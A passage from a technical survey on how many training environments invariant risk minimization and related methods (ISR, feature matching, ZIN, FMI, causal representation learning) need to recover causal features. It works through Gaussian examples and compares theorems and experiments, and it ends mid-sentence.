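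Z₁ represents the causal features. The equations make it an effect of Y, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that Z₁ could equally well cause Y, since both directions fit the same joint distribution. Z₁ can therefore also include effects of Y that no environment changes.

Their Theorem 5.1 shows that if E > dₑ, the IRM solution is, under mild conditions, the best classifier on Z₁. It also shows that if E ≤ dₑ and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, some linear representation satisfies the constraint, uses Z₂, and has a lower training error than the best classifier on Z₁. The IRM solution therefore relies on spurious features in this second case.

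Rosenfeld and colleagues expect most realistic problems to fall below the threshold. In complex data such as images, they expect far more spurious dimensions than causal ones, and fewer environments than dimensions of either kind.

The proof for E ≤ dₑ constructs a direction p in the space of spurious features along which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. The feature p·Z₂ has mean p·μₑ in the positive class, mean −p·μₑ in the negative class, and variance σₑ² (taking p to have length 1). For two Gaussian classes like these, the best weight on the feature is twice the mean divided by the variance, or 2(p·μₑ)/σₑ². This weight is the same in every environment if

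> p·μₑ = μ̃ · σₑ² for every training environment e,

with a single number μ̃. These are E linear equations in dₑ unknowns, so they have a solution whenever E ≤ dₑ and the means are linearly independent. Rosenfeld and colleagues choose the p with the largest μ̃, which is the most predictive one. Z₁ and Z₂ are independent given Y, so adding Z₁ to the representation doesn't change the best weight on p·Z₂, and the pair (Z₁, p·Z₂) satisfies the constraint.

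The distribution of p·Z₂ need not be the same in every environment. Suppose the spurious means are (2, 1) with variance 1 in one environment and (1, 2) with variance 2 in the other. The second spurious feature's mean equals its variance in both environments, so its best weight is 2 in both and IRM accepts it.

### Two environments and two spurious features

In this example, all the variances are 1 and the labels are balanced. The one causal feature has m = 1, and the two spurious features have means (2, 1) in the first training environment and (1, 2) in the second. Each spurious feature is unstable by itself, because its best weight is 4 in one environment and 2 in the other. But their sum has mean 3 in both. The corresponding unit direction is p = (1, 1)/√2, with p·μₑ = 3/√2 ≈ 2.12.

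The best classifier on Z₁ and p·Z₂ gives them weights of 2 and 4.24. The table shows its accuracy in training and in a test environment where the spurious means change sign, to (−2, −1) or (−1, −2).

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | 84% | 84% |
| p·Z₂ | 98% | 2% |
| Z₁ and p·Z₂ | 99% | 7% |

IRM learns the classifier in the last row. Linear ERM learns the same one from equal amounts of data from the two environments, so the IRM constraint has no effect here. Swapping the two spurious features swaps the two environments, so ERM gives both features the same weight, and the classifier in the last row is the best one that does this.

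Penalising differences in error between environments would not help either, because this classifier has the same error in both. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this more generally when the spurious variances are equal.

The middle row is an instance of their Theorem 5.3. With E ≤ dₑ and linearly independent means, the classifier on p·Z₂ alone satisfies the constraint. Unless the labels are very unbalanced, it also makes fewer errors than the causal classifier in every environment where σₑμ̃ exceeds the length of m divided by τ. In the example, these two quantities are 2.12 and 1. So we can't conclude from a low training error that the IRM solution is close to the causal one.

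In their simulations with unit variances, μ̃ was close to √(dₑ − E), where dₑ is the number of spurious features and E is the number of environments. By that rule, the purely spurious classifier outperforms the causal one until E reaches about dₑ minus the number of causal features. With 100 spurious and 10 causal features, that would take about 90 environments.

### Adding a third environment

A third environment with spurious mean (1, 1), for example, would rule out p. The best weight on p·Z₂ is 2.83 in that environment and 4.24 in the other two, so no single classifier on (Z₁, p·Z₂) is optimal in all three.

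No other combination of features can replace it. Any combined feature aZ₁ + b·Z₂ has the same variance in every environment, and its mean in the positive class is a + b·μₑ. Its best weight is therefore constant only if b·μₑ is constant, so b must be orthogonal to every difference between the means μₑ. The means of the first two environments differ by (1, −1), so b must be a multiple of (1, 1). Those of the first and third differ by (1, 0), which leaves only b = 0. IRM then returns the causal classifier, with 84% accuracy in every environment.

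When the variances are equal, each independent difference between the means removes one dimension from the possible values of b, which is why the threshold is dₑ + 1 environments.

The third mean must also lie off the line through the first two. The coordinates of each of the means (0, 3), (1.5, 1.5) and (5, −2) sum to 3, so p remains as predictive as before, even though the third environment reverses the link between Y and the second spurious feature. A hundred more environments on this line would not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore require that no mean be an affine combination of the other means on which it linearly depends, a condition they compare to linear general position in the original theorem.

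IRM can need one more environment when the variances differ between environments. Theorem 5.1 also requires a certain ratio of variances and means to differ between at least two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that almost all environments satisfy this condition, but with exactly dₑ + 1 environments the ratio is always the same, so the condition cannot hold. Suppose a single spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The best weight on the feature Z₁ + 0.414·Z₂ is then 2.414 in both environments. This feature is 90% accurate in the first and 93% in the second, compared with 84% for Z₁, so IRM selects it even though E exceeds dₑ. A third environment with mean 3 and variance 1 rules it out.

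Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the threshold in simulations with three causal and six spurious features. The causal features gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones gave 99.8% as long as their correlations held. With six or fewer environments, IRM behaved like ERM and failed when the correlations reversed, except in a few six-environment runs that found the invariant solution. With more than six, its accuracy after the reversal was close to that of the best causal classifier. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution without careful tuning of the penalty weight and learning rate.

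### Recovering the causal features from class means or covariances

The threshold applies to IRM's objective, but a different method may get more information from the same environments. In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) use the same Gaussian model and propose two versions of a method that estimates the spurious directions before training the classifier.

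ISR-Mean uses the average of X in the positive class:

1. Compute this average in each environment. The contribution of Z₁ is the same everywhere, so the averages differ only because of Z₂.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the averages vary.
3. Project the data onto the directions in which they do not vary.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the projected data.

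With unlimited data in each environment, ISR-Mean recovers the causal features from dₑ + 1 environments, provided that no mean is an affine combination of the others. This is no fewer than IRM needs, but ISR-Mean requires no assumption about the variances. In the last example, where IRM failed with two environments, the class averages of (Z₁, Z₂) are (1, 1) and (1, 2). They differ only in Z₂, so ISR-Mean correctly discards Z₂. ISR-Mean also avoids IRM's difficult optimisation problem.

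With too few environments, ISR-Mean cannot distinguish Z₁ from p·Z₂. When the spurious means are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the averages vary in only one direction, and they do not vary along either Z₁ or p·Z₂.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) reduces the number of environments needed to about dₑ/k + 1 for a problem with k classes, since each environment supplies k class averages. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, 11 environments could be enough. The reduction depends on the class averages shifting in different directions, because ten averages that shift in parallel provide no more information than one. For regression, the number is again dₑ + 1.

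ISR-Cov uses covariances and needs only two environments. Within a class, the covariance of Z₁ is the same in both, so subtracting one covariance matrix of X from the other leaves only the contribution of Z₂. If σₑ differs between the environments, the resulting matrix reveals every spurious direction. In the earlier pair of environments, with means (2, 1) and (1, 2) and variances 1 and 2, IRM accepts the second spurious feature, whereas ISR-Cov removes both spurious features. So whether two environments are diverse enough depends on the method as well as on the environments.

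ISR-Cov relies on the variance changing between environments in every spurious direction. If the variances are equal across environments, as with 99% training accuracy, their difference is zero and the method learns nothing. If the variance changes in only some spurious directions, the method removes only those. This second failure can't occur in the model, because all the spurious features in an environment have the same variance.

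ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov also need the distribution of the causal features given the label to stay the same. IRM needs only the average label given the features to stay the same, and this difference matters when the features are causes. Suppose Z₁ has class means of ±1 and variance 1 in one environment, and class means of ±1.5 and variance 1.5 in another. The best weight on Z₁ is 2 in both, so Y depends on Z₁ in the same way and only the distribution of the cause has changed. If the mean of a single spurious feature Z₂ also moves from 1 to 2, the class averages are (1, 1) and (1.5, 2). ISR-Mean then keeps the combination 2Z₁ − Z₂, which contains the spurious feature. ISR-Cov also fails, because it classifies Z₁ as spurious when Z₁'s variance changes.

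Wang and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic data with five causal and five spurious features. When the spurious variances were all equal, their methods matched the best causal classifier once there were more than five environments, and IRM needed more environments to do so. When the spurious variances differed, one of their methods, ISR-Cov, matched that classifier with two environments, while the other methods hardly improved.

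They also applied both versions to features from trained neural networks. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the background as the environment. An ERM network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. For a network already trained to do well on its worst group, accuracy barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.4% with ISR-Mean and 91.0% with ISR-Cov. With two environments, the theorem for ISR-Mean covers only one spurious dimension, and a network's features may not follow the Gaussian model. The gains are therefore evidence that the methods are useful, but not that two environments met the theorems' conditions.

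### Matching features in rounds

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows the spurious features' covariances to differ in more complicated ways. In each environment, the covariance matrix is the sum of an arbitrary matrix and an independent random one. The random part makes exact coincidences between environments very unlikely. Under this assumption, the paper's algorithm recovers the causal features with high probability from a number of environments proportional to the logarithm of dₑ, up to smaller factors.

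The algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round:

1. Find the largest set of feature combinations whose second moments, given the label, are the same in every environment of the group.
2. Discard everything else.
3. Repeat with the next group until only as many dimensions remain as there are causal features, a number the user must know.
4. Train a classifier on what remains.

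The causal features pass every round because their distribution given the label never changes. Some spurious combinations may match by chance in one group, but they are unlikely to match again in a group that was not used to select them. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 of them to about one. Searching for all the matching features in a single step across every environment would make it easier for spurious combinations to match in all of them.

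Chen and colleagues prove that even with random covariances, a purely spurious predictor satisfies the IRM constraint whenever E ≤ dₑ and the means are linearly independent. With two spurious features, the weights that satisfy the constraint in one environment form an ellipse through the origin. Two such ellipses cross at the origin, so they must cross at least once more, and the second crossing is a spurious predictor. With means (2, 1) and (1, 2), the ellipses are circles that cross again at (1.5, 1.5), which is the direction p. Random covariances reshape the ellipses and move the second crossing but cannot remove it.

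The matching algorithm fails if the spurious covariances do not vary enough. In the same example, Z₁ and p·Z₂ have identical distributions given the label in both environments, so the algorithm keeps both. Like ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov, it may also discard a cause whose distribution given the label changes.

Under their assumption, two environments would be enough for a method that subtracts one covariance matrix from the other, as ISR-Cov does. Chen and colleagues include such a method in an appendix but call it "extremely brittle" because it depends heavily on the exact form of the model. They prefer matching because it extends to neural networks.

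To test that extension, Chen and colleagues added a row of noise pixels to handwritten digits. In training, the average noise identified the digit, and its covariance varied across 12 environments. In testing, the noise was unrelated to the digit. With a three-layer network, ERM reached 56.0% accuracy and IRM 56.1%. Matching feature distributions at the last layer raised this to 65.2%, and matching at every layer to 77.9%. The matching networks learned to classify and match at the same time, because the original algorithm would not have found features that identify the digits. Chen and colleagues also chose every method's settings by its test accuracy, which would not be possible if the test environment were unknown.

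### Data without environment labels

All these methods need to know which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that without this information, it is impossible to tell from the data which features are invariant, even if the data come from diverse environments. In its example, which has a binary label Y and two binary features, two different processes could have produced the data.

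| | How often X₁ agrees with Y | How often X₂ agrees with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Process A | 75% in both environments | 80% and 90% |
| Process B | 80% and 70% | 85% in both environments |

If the two environments are equally large, both processes give the same pooled distribution, in which X₁ agrees with Y 75% of the time and X₂ 85% of the time. X₁ is the invariant feature in process A, and X₂ in process B. A method that uses only the pooled data must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one. Environment labels make the processes easy to tell apart.

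Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to Y, another process produces the same distribution but has some spurious feature as a cause of Y. With one causal and one spurious feature, the new process draws the spurious feature first, then Y given that feature, and then the original cause given both. More data would not help tell the two processes apart, since they produce the same distribution.

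They demonstrated the problem with two versions of Colored MNIST. The invariant feature is digit shape in the standard version, as in process A, and colour in the other, as in process B. With environment labels, IRM reached 66.4% test accuracy on the standard version and 84.7% on the other. EIIL, a method that infers environments from the errors of a first model, reached 67.2% and 17.8%. It assumes that the first model learned the spurious feature, which is true only in the standard version.

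### Training on one environment

Li and Xie's (2025) *Feature Matching Intervention* (FMI) makes the same assumption and trains on a single environment. It first trains an ERM network, then selects a subset of the data in which both labels are equally common among the examples that the network assigns to each class. The network's predictions carry no information about the label in this subset, so a second network trained on it has to rely on some other feature. Li and Xie describe the selection as imitating an intervention that cuts the link between the spurious feature and Y.

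FMI's second network provably has the lowest possible worst-case error if its first network relies on the spurious feature. The proof also assumes that a linear rule determines the label from the causal features, that a fixed share of labels is then flipped at random, and that the features have the same range in every environment. FMI uses the assumption about the first network in place of further environments, and the processes of Lin and colleagues show what happens when that assumption is wrong. On the pooled data, ERM follows X₂, which agrees with Y more often than X₁ does. FMI then balances the data so that X₂ no longer predicts Y, and learns X₁. This is correct for process A, but for process B it replaces an invariant feature with a spurious one. If X₁ agrees with Y only 10% of the time in a test environment for process B, FMI's accuracy is 10%, while ERM's stays at 85%.

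Li and Xie's results on Colored MNIST show a similar contrast. When colour was strongly and consistently related to the label in training and the test environment reversed that relation, FMI reached 57.9% accuracy, while ERM and IRM each reached 10.0%. When the training environments had opposite relations between colour and label, FMI reached only 27.0%, compared with 49.9% for ERM. Li and Xie attribute this to the lack of a spurious signal, which their method assumes is present.

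They suggest testing the assumption on a small sample from a second environment, by checking whether the relation between the first network's predictions and the label has changed. In their experiment, 200 images were enough to detect the change. FMI can thus train on one environment, but testing its main assumption takes two. If the spurious feature has the same relation to the label in both, the test finds no change and the user keeps the ERM network.

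### Inferring environments from other information

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses additional information about each example, such as when or where somebody recorded it. It searches for the division of the data into environments that makes the current features look least invariant, and at the same time for features that remain invariant under every such division. For the case where the method selects among observed features, they prove that two conditions on the additional information are sufficient, given some further assumptions on the features and the model:

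- No division based on it helps to predict Y once the causal features are known.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on it does help to predict Y once that feature is known.

They also show that both conditions are necessary, under slightly different background assumptions. ZIN drops a causal feature if the first condition fails, and keeps any spurious feature for which the second fails. The second condition is the same diversity requirement, applied to the divisions that the additional information makes possible.

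In process A, the environment label satisfies both conditions, but the signal is weak. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X₂ is 0.610 bits on the pooled data, and 0.595 bits on average if the environment is also known. IRM-like methods have to detect this difference of about 0.014 bits to reject X₂.

The first condition rules out some ways of dividing the data. If one environment contains all the positive examples and the other all the negative ones, the environment reveals the label, and even the causal features no longer look invariant. Lin and colleagues prove that the condition also fails if a method can assign each example to an environment freely, as EIIL does. They advise against dividing the data by any variable that is a direct cause or effect of Y. When they trained models to predict land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them on Africa, dividing by location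 gave 66.1% accuracy and dividing by climate gave 62.5%. They attribute the gap to the fact that climate itself helps to predict land cover.

One of their synthetic experiments measures the effect of diversity directly. The causal feature agreed with the label 80% of the time. The spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period, and less often in the second half. The table gives the worst accuracy over four test environments.

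| Agreement in the second half | ERM | ZIN, given the time | IRM, given the true environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25.8% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 80% | 15.1% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 90% | 7.6% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ZIN performs only slightly worse for having to infer the environments. Both methods get worse as the two halves become more alike, even though there are still two environments and they still differ. With unlimited data, any difference would be enough to reject this spurious feature, so the decline reflects how hard it is to detect and penalise a small difference in practice.

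The amount of additional information matters too. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities. Smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. They gave ZIN other attributes, such as age and glasses, but not gender. With one attribute, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender.

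ZIN does not lower the number of environments that the linear theory requires. Lin and colleagues' guarantee for linear mixtures of causal and spurious features assumes that the data can be divided into environments in linear general position.

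## Is a finite number of environments enough when the representation is nonlinear?

A finite number of environments is usually not enough for IRM on its own. If the representation Φ can be any function, spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint in any finite number of environments, with some exceptions described below. Methods that also make assumptions about how the data are generated can succeed with finitely many.

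The counting arguments for linear predictors do not apply to nonlinear representations, because a nonlinear function has no fixed number of coefficients for the environments to constrain. Arjovsky and colleagues considered the assumption that each environment still removes one degree of freedom from Φ, but could not state it as a precise condition.

### A nonlinear feature that passes in two environments

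One case of the Gaussian classification model from the previous section has one causal feature Z₁, one spurious feature Z₂ and balanced labels. All variances are 1, and Z₁ has mean Y. Z₂ has mean Y in the first environment and 2Y in the second. Two environments exceed the linear threshold for one spurious feature, so linear IRM discards Z₂.

Now let a nonlinear feature g be the sign of Z₂ when Z₂ lies between −3 and 3, and the opposite sign otherwise. For examples with Y = 1, g is wrong if Z₂ is between −3 and 0 or above 3. These two errors have probabilities of 15.9% and 2.3% in the first environment, and 2.3% and 15.9% in the second, so g agrees with the label 81.9% of the time in both. (A cut-off of 3.0002 makes the two agreement rates exactly equal.) It therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and so does the pair (Z₁, g), which is 89% accurate in training, compared with 84% for Z₁ alone.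 If the mean of Z₂ rises to 6Y in a test environment, g is almost always wrong, and the pair's accuracy falls to 60%.

Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that two environments are often enough because the average of Y given the features cannot be the same in both unless the features are causal. Here the averages match for a feature that ignores the cause. In Colored MNIST, colour has only two values, so the averages cannot match for any function of colour alone.

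A third environment in which Z₂ has mean 3Y rules out g, but not every feature of this kind. Lyapunov's convexity theorem implies that, with two exceptions, for any finite number of such environments some two-valued function of Z₂ predicts Y equally well in all of them. No function of Z₂ alone can do so if Z₂ is uninformative in one of the environments, or if one environment exactly reverses the link between Z₂ and Y in another. The exact constraint therefore rules out all such features only if the environments include one of these cases, and adding more environments of other kinds does not help.

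### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

In practice, IRM uses a penalty, which a predictor can make tiny without satisfying the constraint. Theorem 6.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues is based on this gap. They use the same Gaussian model with dₑ spurious features, and the observed input can be any function of Z₁ and Z₂ that loses no information about them.

The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional Gaussians. If the dₑ components of Z₂ all have variance 1, nearly every example lies at a distance of about √dₑ from the mean of its class. A ball of radius √(ε·dₑ) around that mean, with ε somewhat above 1, then contains almost the whole class. The predictor works as follows:

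1. Place a ball around both class means, μₑ and −μₑ, of every training environment.
2. If Z₂ lies in one of the balls, Φ outputs Z₁ and replaces Z₂ with 0.
3. Otherwise, Φ outputs both Z₁ and Z₂.
4. The final predictor gives Z₁ its causal weights and gives Z₂ the weights that minimise the average training error.

Inside the balls this is the best causal classifier, and outside them it is the ERM classifier. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

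> p = exp(−dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8).

With dₑ = 1000 and ε = 1.5, the exponent is −31.25 and p is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The IRM penalty is at most of order p²(c·dₑ + m), where c depends only on ε, and m is the average squared length of the means μₑ. If m is also 1000, the bound is about 10⁻²³. Using Z₂ outside the balls changes the training error in proportion to p, while the penalty is proportional to p². So if ERM has the lower error outside the balls, this predictor can score better than the causal one at any fixed penalty weight, once dₑ is large enough.

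The theorem then applies to any test environment whose mean is at least (√ε + δ)√dₑ from the centre of every ball. There the predictor matches ERM on all but a fraction q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π) of examples, where E is the number of training environments. For ε = 1.5, this condition requires a shift of more than 1.2 standard deviations per spurious feature. Direct calculation for dₑ = 1000 shows that a shift of one standard deviation per feature is already enough to move practically all examples out of a ball. Two means drawn independently from a standard Gaussian differ by about 1.4 standard deviations per feature, so even a new environment from the same population as the training ones would usually fall outside the balls.

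If the new environment also reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than 97.5% − q of examples. This part of the theorem assumes that ERM's weights on Z₂ work reasonably well in every training environment. Exactly reversing a single training environment does no harm, because it only swaps two balls.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM can fail unless the training environments approximately cover the space of possible environments, and that with such coverage ERM or robust training should do just as well. The second claim is convincing for robust training, but less so for ERM. Suppose a spurious feature can have only two relations to the label, one the reverse of the other, and nine training environments have the first while one has the second. Coverage is complete, but ERM still uses the feature because it helps in most of the data, whereas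 the exact IRM constraint rules it out.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 6.1 proves that a bad predictor with a near-zero penalty exists, but not that training would find it. With p at 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, a dataset of a billion examples would probably have none outside the balls, so fitting the data would neither favour this predictor nor rule it out. How a trained network treats inputs outside the balls depends on its architecture, starting weights and optimiser, which the theorem does not cover.

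The construction also needs many spurious dimensions. With dₑ = 10 and ε = 1.5, the bound on p is 0.73, so the predictor may behave like ERM on much of the training data and incur a noticeable penalty. Larger balls would reduce p, but the predictor would then fail only if the test environment were further away.

### Predicting beyond the training support

Even if training finds the causal features, the final predictor's values outside the training support may be undetermined. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* states what one must assume to predict there. The training data must at least determine the causal function on the training support. This is enough if interventions keep the inputs within that support and either at least one of them makes the inputs independent of hidden common causes, or all of them preserve the hidden causes' influence on the inputs.

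If interventions move the inputs beyond the training support, we must also assume that any two candidate functions that agree on the support agree everywhere. This holds for linear functions if the inputs vary in every direction, and for smooth functions that continue as straight lines beyond the support. It does not hold for the set of all continuous functions, and the paper proves that any predictor can then have an arbitrarily large excess error under some model that fits the training data perfectly.

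A limit on the slope is a compromise between these extremes. Suppose the causal function never changes faster than K per unit of input and test inputs lie at most δ from the training support. If the interventions make the inputs independent of hidden causes, a predictor that is correct on the support and obeys the same limit has a worst-case squared error at most 4δ²K² above the best possible. In the earlier example, where Y = X₁ for inputs between 0 and 1, setting K = 1 means that the true value and the prediction at X₁ = 2 could each be anything from 0 to 2, so the squared error can reach 4. At X₁ = 1.1, it is at most 0.04.

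A new environment that affects Y only through the inputs can cause the same difficulty by shifting them to values that no training environment contained. The number of training environments does not determine whether this will happen. The paper's method, NILE, assumes that the causal function extends linearly beyond the training inputs. It also uses an instrument, an observed variable that affects Y only through X, to separate the effect of X from hidden influences.

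Linearity solves both problems in the linear theorems. A linear Φ cannot treat Z₂ one way inside a ball and another way outside it, and a linear final predictor extends to inputs of any size. Nonlinear methods need other assumptions to replace linearity.

### Nonlinear IRM through latent variables

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that a few latent (unobserved) variables generate the input, through a function that is the same in every environment. Their method, iCaRL, has three steps:

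1. Recover the latent variables with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress the input and reconstruct it.
2. Find the causes of Y among them. Two causes of Y become more dependent on each other once Y is known, so the method looks for pairs with this property.
3. Train a predictor on the causes alone.

Step 1 replaces the IRM constraint with a model of the full data. Given the label and the environment, the latent variables X must have a density of the exponential-family form

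> p(X | Y, E) ∝ Q(X) · exp(T(X) · λ(Y, E)),

where E now denotes the environment, Q is a fixed function, T(X) is a list of k statistics and λ(Y, E) gives their weights. For a Gaussian variable, the statistics are its value and its square. The variability condition requires k + 1 combinations of label and environment whose weight vectors, after subtracting one of them from the rest, are linearly independent. These differences must span all k dimensions, so this is a condition about spanning in the algebraic sense, but for the parameters of a distribution.

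Each latent variable has at least two statistics, so ten latent variables require at least 21 combinations of label value and environment. That means 11 environments for a binary label but only three for a label with ten classes. Lu and colleagues note that with enough label values, the environments are unnecessary for this step. Dependence between the latent variables adds more statistics, which increases the number of combinations required.

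Under these conditions and with unlimited data, the paper proves that the predictor is optimal over all environments. The proof relies on the assumed density, which gives every value of the causes some probability in training, so no causal values are unseen.

The experiments are less conclusive. Lu and colleagues used the example X₁ → Y → X₂ with Y equal to X₁, and passed both inputs through a random neural network. Only the noise in X₂ varied, and it was much larger in testing. ERM had a mean squared test error of 221, IRM 150 and iCaRL 28. Recovering latent variables, as iCaRL does, reduced the error, but all three methods did much worse than always predicting 0, which would give an error of about 1 because Y has variance 1. When they used the original inputs or a linear mixture of them, ERM and IRM had almost no error, while iCaRL's was about 1.

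### One or more interventions per latent variable

Causal representation learning also tries to recover latent variables, and often the causal graph that connects them. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that many of the field's methods rely on the same idea: an intervention changes only some of the latent variables, and the learner looks for a representation of the rest.

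They prove that one intervention per latent variable can be enough, even if the function that mixes the variables into the input is nonlinear and unknown. The interventions can be soft, meaning that they change how a variable responds to its parents without cutting it off from them. The learner also needs observational data and must know the causal order of the targets. For a chain A → B → C, the argument runs as follows:

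1. An intervention on C leaves the joint distribution of A and B unchanged. Comparing this environment with the observational one isolates A and B as a block.
2. Interventions on A and B leave the slope of the log-density with respect to C unchanged, which isolates C.
3. With C removed, the same comparisons separate A from B.

This recovers each variable up to a one-to-one transformation. The interventions must satisfy interventional discrepancy, which requires the slope of the log-density of the target given its parents to change at almost every value. Moving a Gaussian's mean from 0 to 1 satisfies this condition, since the slope changes by 1 everywhere. Changing a variable's distribution only above some threshold does not, because the slope below it stays the same.

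The theorem needs further conditions to rule out folded features. If B is Gaussian with variance 1 and its mean moves from 0 to 1, the feature (B − ½)² has the same distribution before and after. Yao and colleagues exclude such features in their definition of an invariance. They also require the representation to keep all the information about the unchanged variables, which leaves no spare dimension for a folded copy of B. IRM, by contrast, allows Φ to discard any information, which is how g and the predictor in Theorem 6.1 satisfy or nearly satisfy its constraint.

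The environments do not have to come from real interventions. In a simulation with a chain of three variables, Yao and colleagues changed the distribution of the middle variable while the last one kept responding to the middle variable's old value, which no intervention on the causal model would produce. Their method still recovered the two unchanged variables, with R² scores of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for the middle one. For recovering these two variables, it was enough that the middle variable's distribution changed and theirs did not.

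### How the number of environments depends on the assumptions

Knowing the order of the targets is a strong assumption when the variables are unobserved. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), a review of the field, reports that results without parametric assumptions use at least two perfect interventions per latent variable, each of which cuts the variable off from its parents. Only some of these results require the learner to know which interventions share a target. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that with linear mixing and a linear causal model, one perfect intervention per variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

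Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow any number of mechanisms to change at once, softly and with unknown targets. They assume that each latent variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, and that these functions are not linear in all environments. Their variability condition requires the first, second and third derivatives of the log-density to change in linearly independent ways. The minimum number of environments is

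> 3n + 3m + t − 2s + 1,

where n is the number of latent variables and s the number that cause no others. The other two terms describe the graph that joins each variable to its parents and joins parents that share a child: m is its number of edges and t its number of triangles. A chain of three variables needs 14 environments, and a chain of ten needs 56.

Ng and colleagues then recover the whole causal graph, though each recovered variable may still be mixed with some of its parents. This mixing matters little for prediction, because the parents of a cause of Y cannot be effects of Y. Their simulations, which use three latent variables, agree with the theory.

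Intervening on several variables at once can also reduce the number of environments needed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, study linear models in which each intervention holds a group of latent variables fixed. For every pair of variables, each must be intervened on in some environment where the other is not. The number of environments needed to meet this condition grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Six interventions are enough for 20 variables, because each variable can be assigned a different set of three interventions. The learner does not need to know the targets, but does need observational data at two noise levels, with a different ratio of noise variances for each variable. Lee and colleagues describe the linear case as a first step towards nonlinear models.

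The table compares the requirements for ten latent variables in a chain.

| Result | Conditions | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Exponential-family latent variables, binary label | At least 11 |
| Yao and colleagues | One soft intervention per variable, known order | 11 |
| Nonparametric results in the 2025 review | Two perfect interventions per variable | At least 20 |
| Ng and colleagues | Any mechanisms change, nonlinear equations, Gaussian noise | At least 56 |
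| Lee and colleagues | Linear model and mixing, grouped interventions | 6, with data at two noise levels |

When the variables are observed directly, Montagna and Locatello need only three environments in total. Most of the results in the table solve a harder problem than IRM, which has to separate the causes of Y from its effects but not from each other. Their environment counts are therefore not lower bounds for predicting Y.

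Recovering the variables does not guarantee a correct causal model either. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example with two latent variables in which the environments meet the conditions of an identifiability theorem. The learner recovers both variables up to order and scale, but the causal model over them is not valid for the interventions considered. The paper concludes that validity requires additional assumptions.

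## If the environments are diverse enough, is IRM's representation a sufficient statistic for the causal features?

Not in general, even if the training environments include every possible intervention on the inputs. A sufficient statistic keeps all the relevant information, and Fokoué's proposition that IRM produces one for the causal features has at least three readings:

- **Recovery:** Φ(X) determines the values of Y's causal parents.
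- **Independence:** once Φ(X) is known, the parents carry no further information about Y.
- **Prediction:** the final predictor outputs the average of Y given its parents.

Recovery implies independence, because if a representation determines the parents, they add no information once the representation is known. But neither claim excludes spurious features, since a representation that keeps every input satisfies both. The prediction claim does exclude them, and it is the only one of the three that the theory of IRM can support.

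### Recovering the parents

Suppose that the only inputs are two causes of Y:

> Y ← X₁ + X₂ + noise,

where the noise is independent of the inputs and has mean zero. Let Φ(X) = X₁ + X₂, and let the final predictor output this sum. The average of Y given a sum of z is z in every environment that leaves Y's equation alone, so the IRM constraint holds. No other predictor has a lower error. This Φ is therefore an IRM solution for any set of environments, including one with do(X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂) for every pair of values. Yet the inputs (1, 3) and (2, 2) both give 4, so Φ(X) does not determine the parents.

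Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove a related result for latent variables. In their model, the learner sees an invertible transformation of latent variables Z, none of which is an effect of Y. For every possible value a, one environment sets all of Z to a, written do(Z = a). The average of Y given Z is then the only predictor with the lowest worst-case error. Under do(Z = a), a predictor's error is the variance of Y's noise plus the squared gap between its output and the true average of Y at a, so a gap at any single a raises the worst case.

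The unique predictor can be split into a representation and a final predictor in many ways. The learner can apply any invertible map to Z and undo it in the final predictor without changing any predictions. This freedom makes it impossible, without further assumptions, to recover each latent variable separately up to order and scale, as Bing and colleagues want to do. Requiring the final predictor to be linear hardly helps. If Y = Z₁ + noise, a linear predictor works as well on (Z₁, Z₂³) as on (Z₁, Z₂), because linearity constrains only the one direction in Z that affects Y.

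Methods that recover latent variables add a separate requirement that the representation keep information. In a table of such methods, Yao and colleagues list a sufficiency term, such as a penalty for failing to reconstruct the input, alongside the invariance term. IRM has no sufficiency term and doesn't need one for prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues say that the whole causal graph is rarely of interest, and that the usual aim is to find the invariances that improve predictions on new distributions.

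### Keeping all the information about Y

The independence claim is weaker than recovery. It holds in the example above, because the sum X₁ + X₂ contains everything the two parents reveal about Y. It fails under squared error if a parent affects only the spread of Y:

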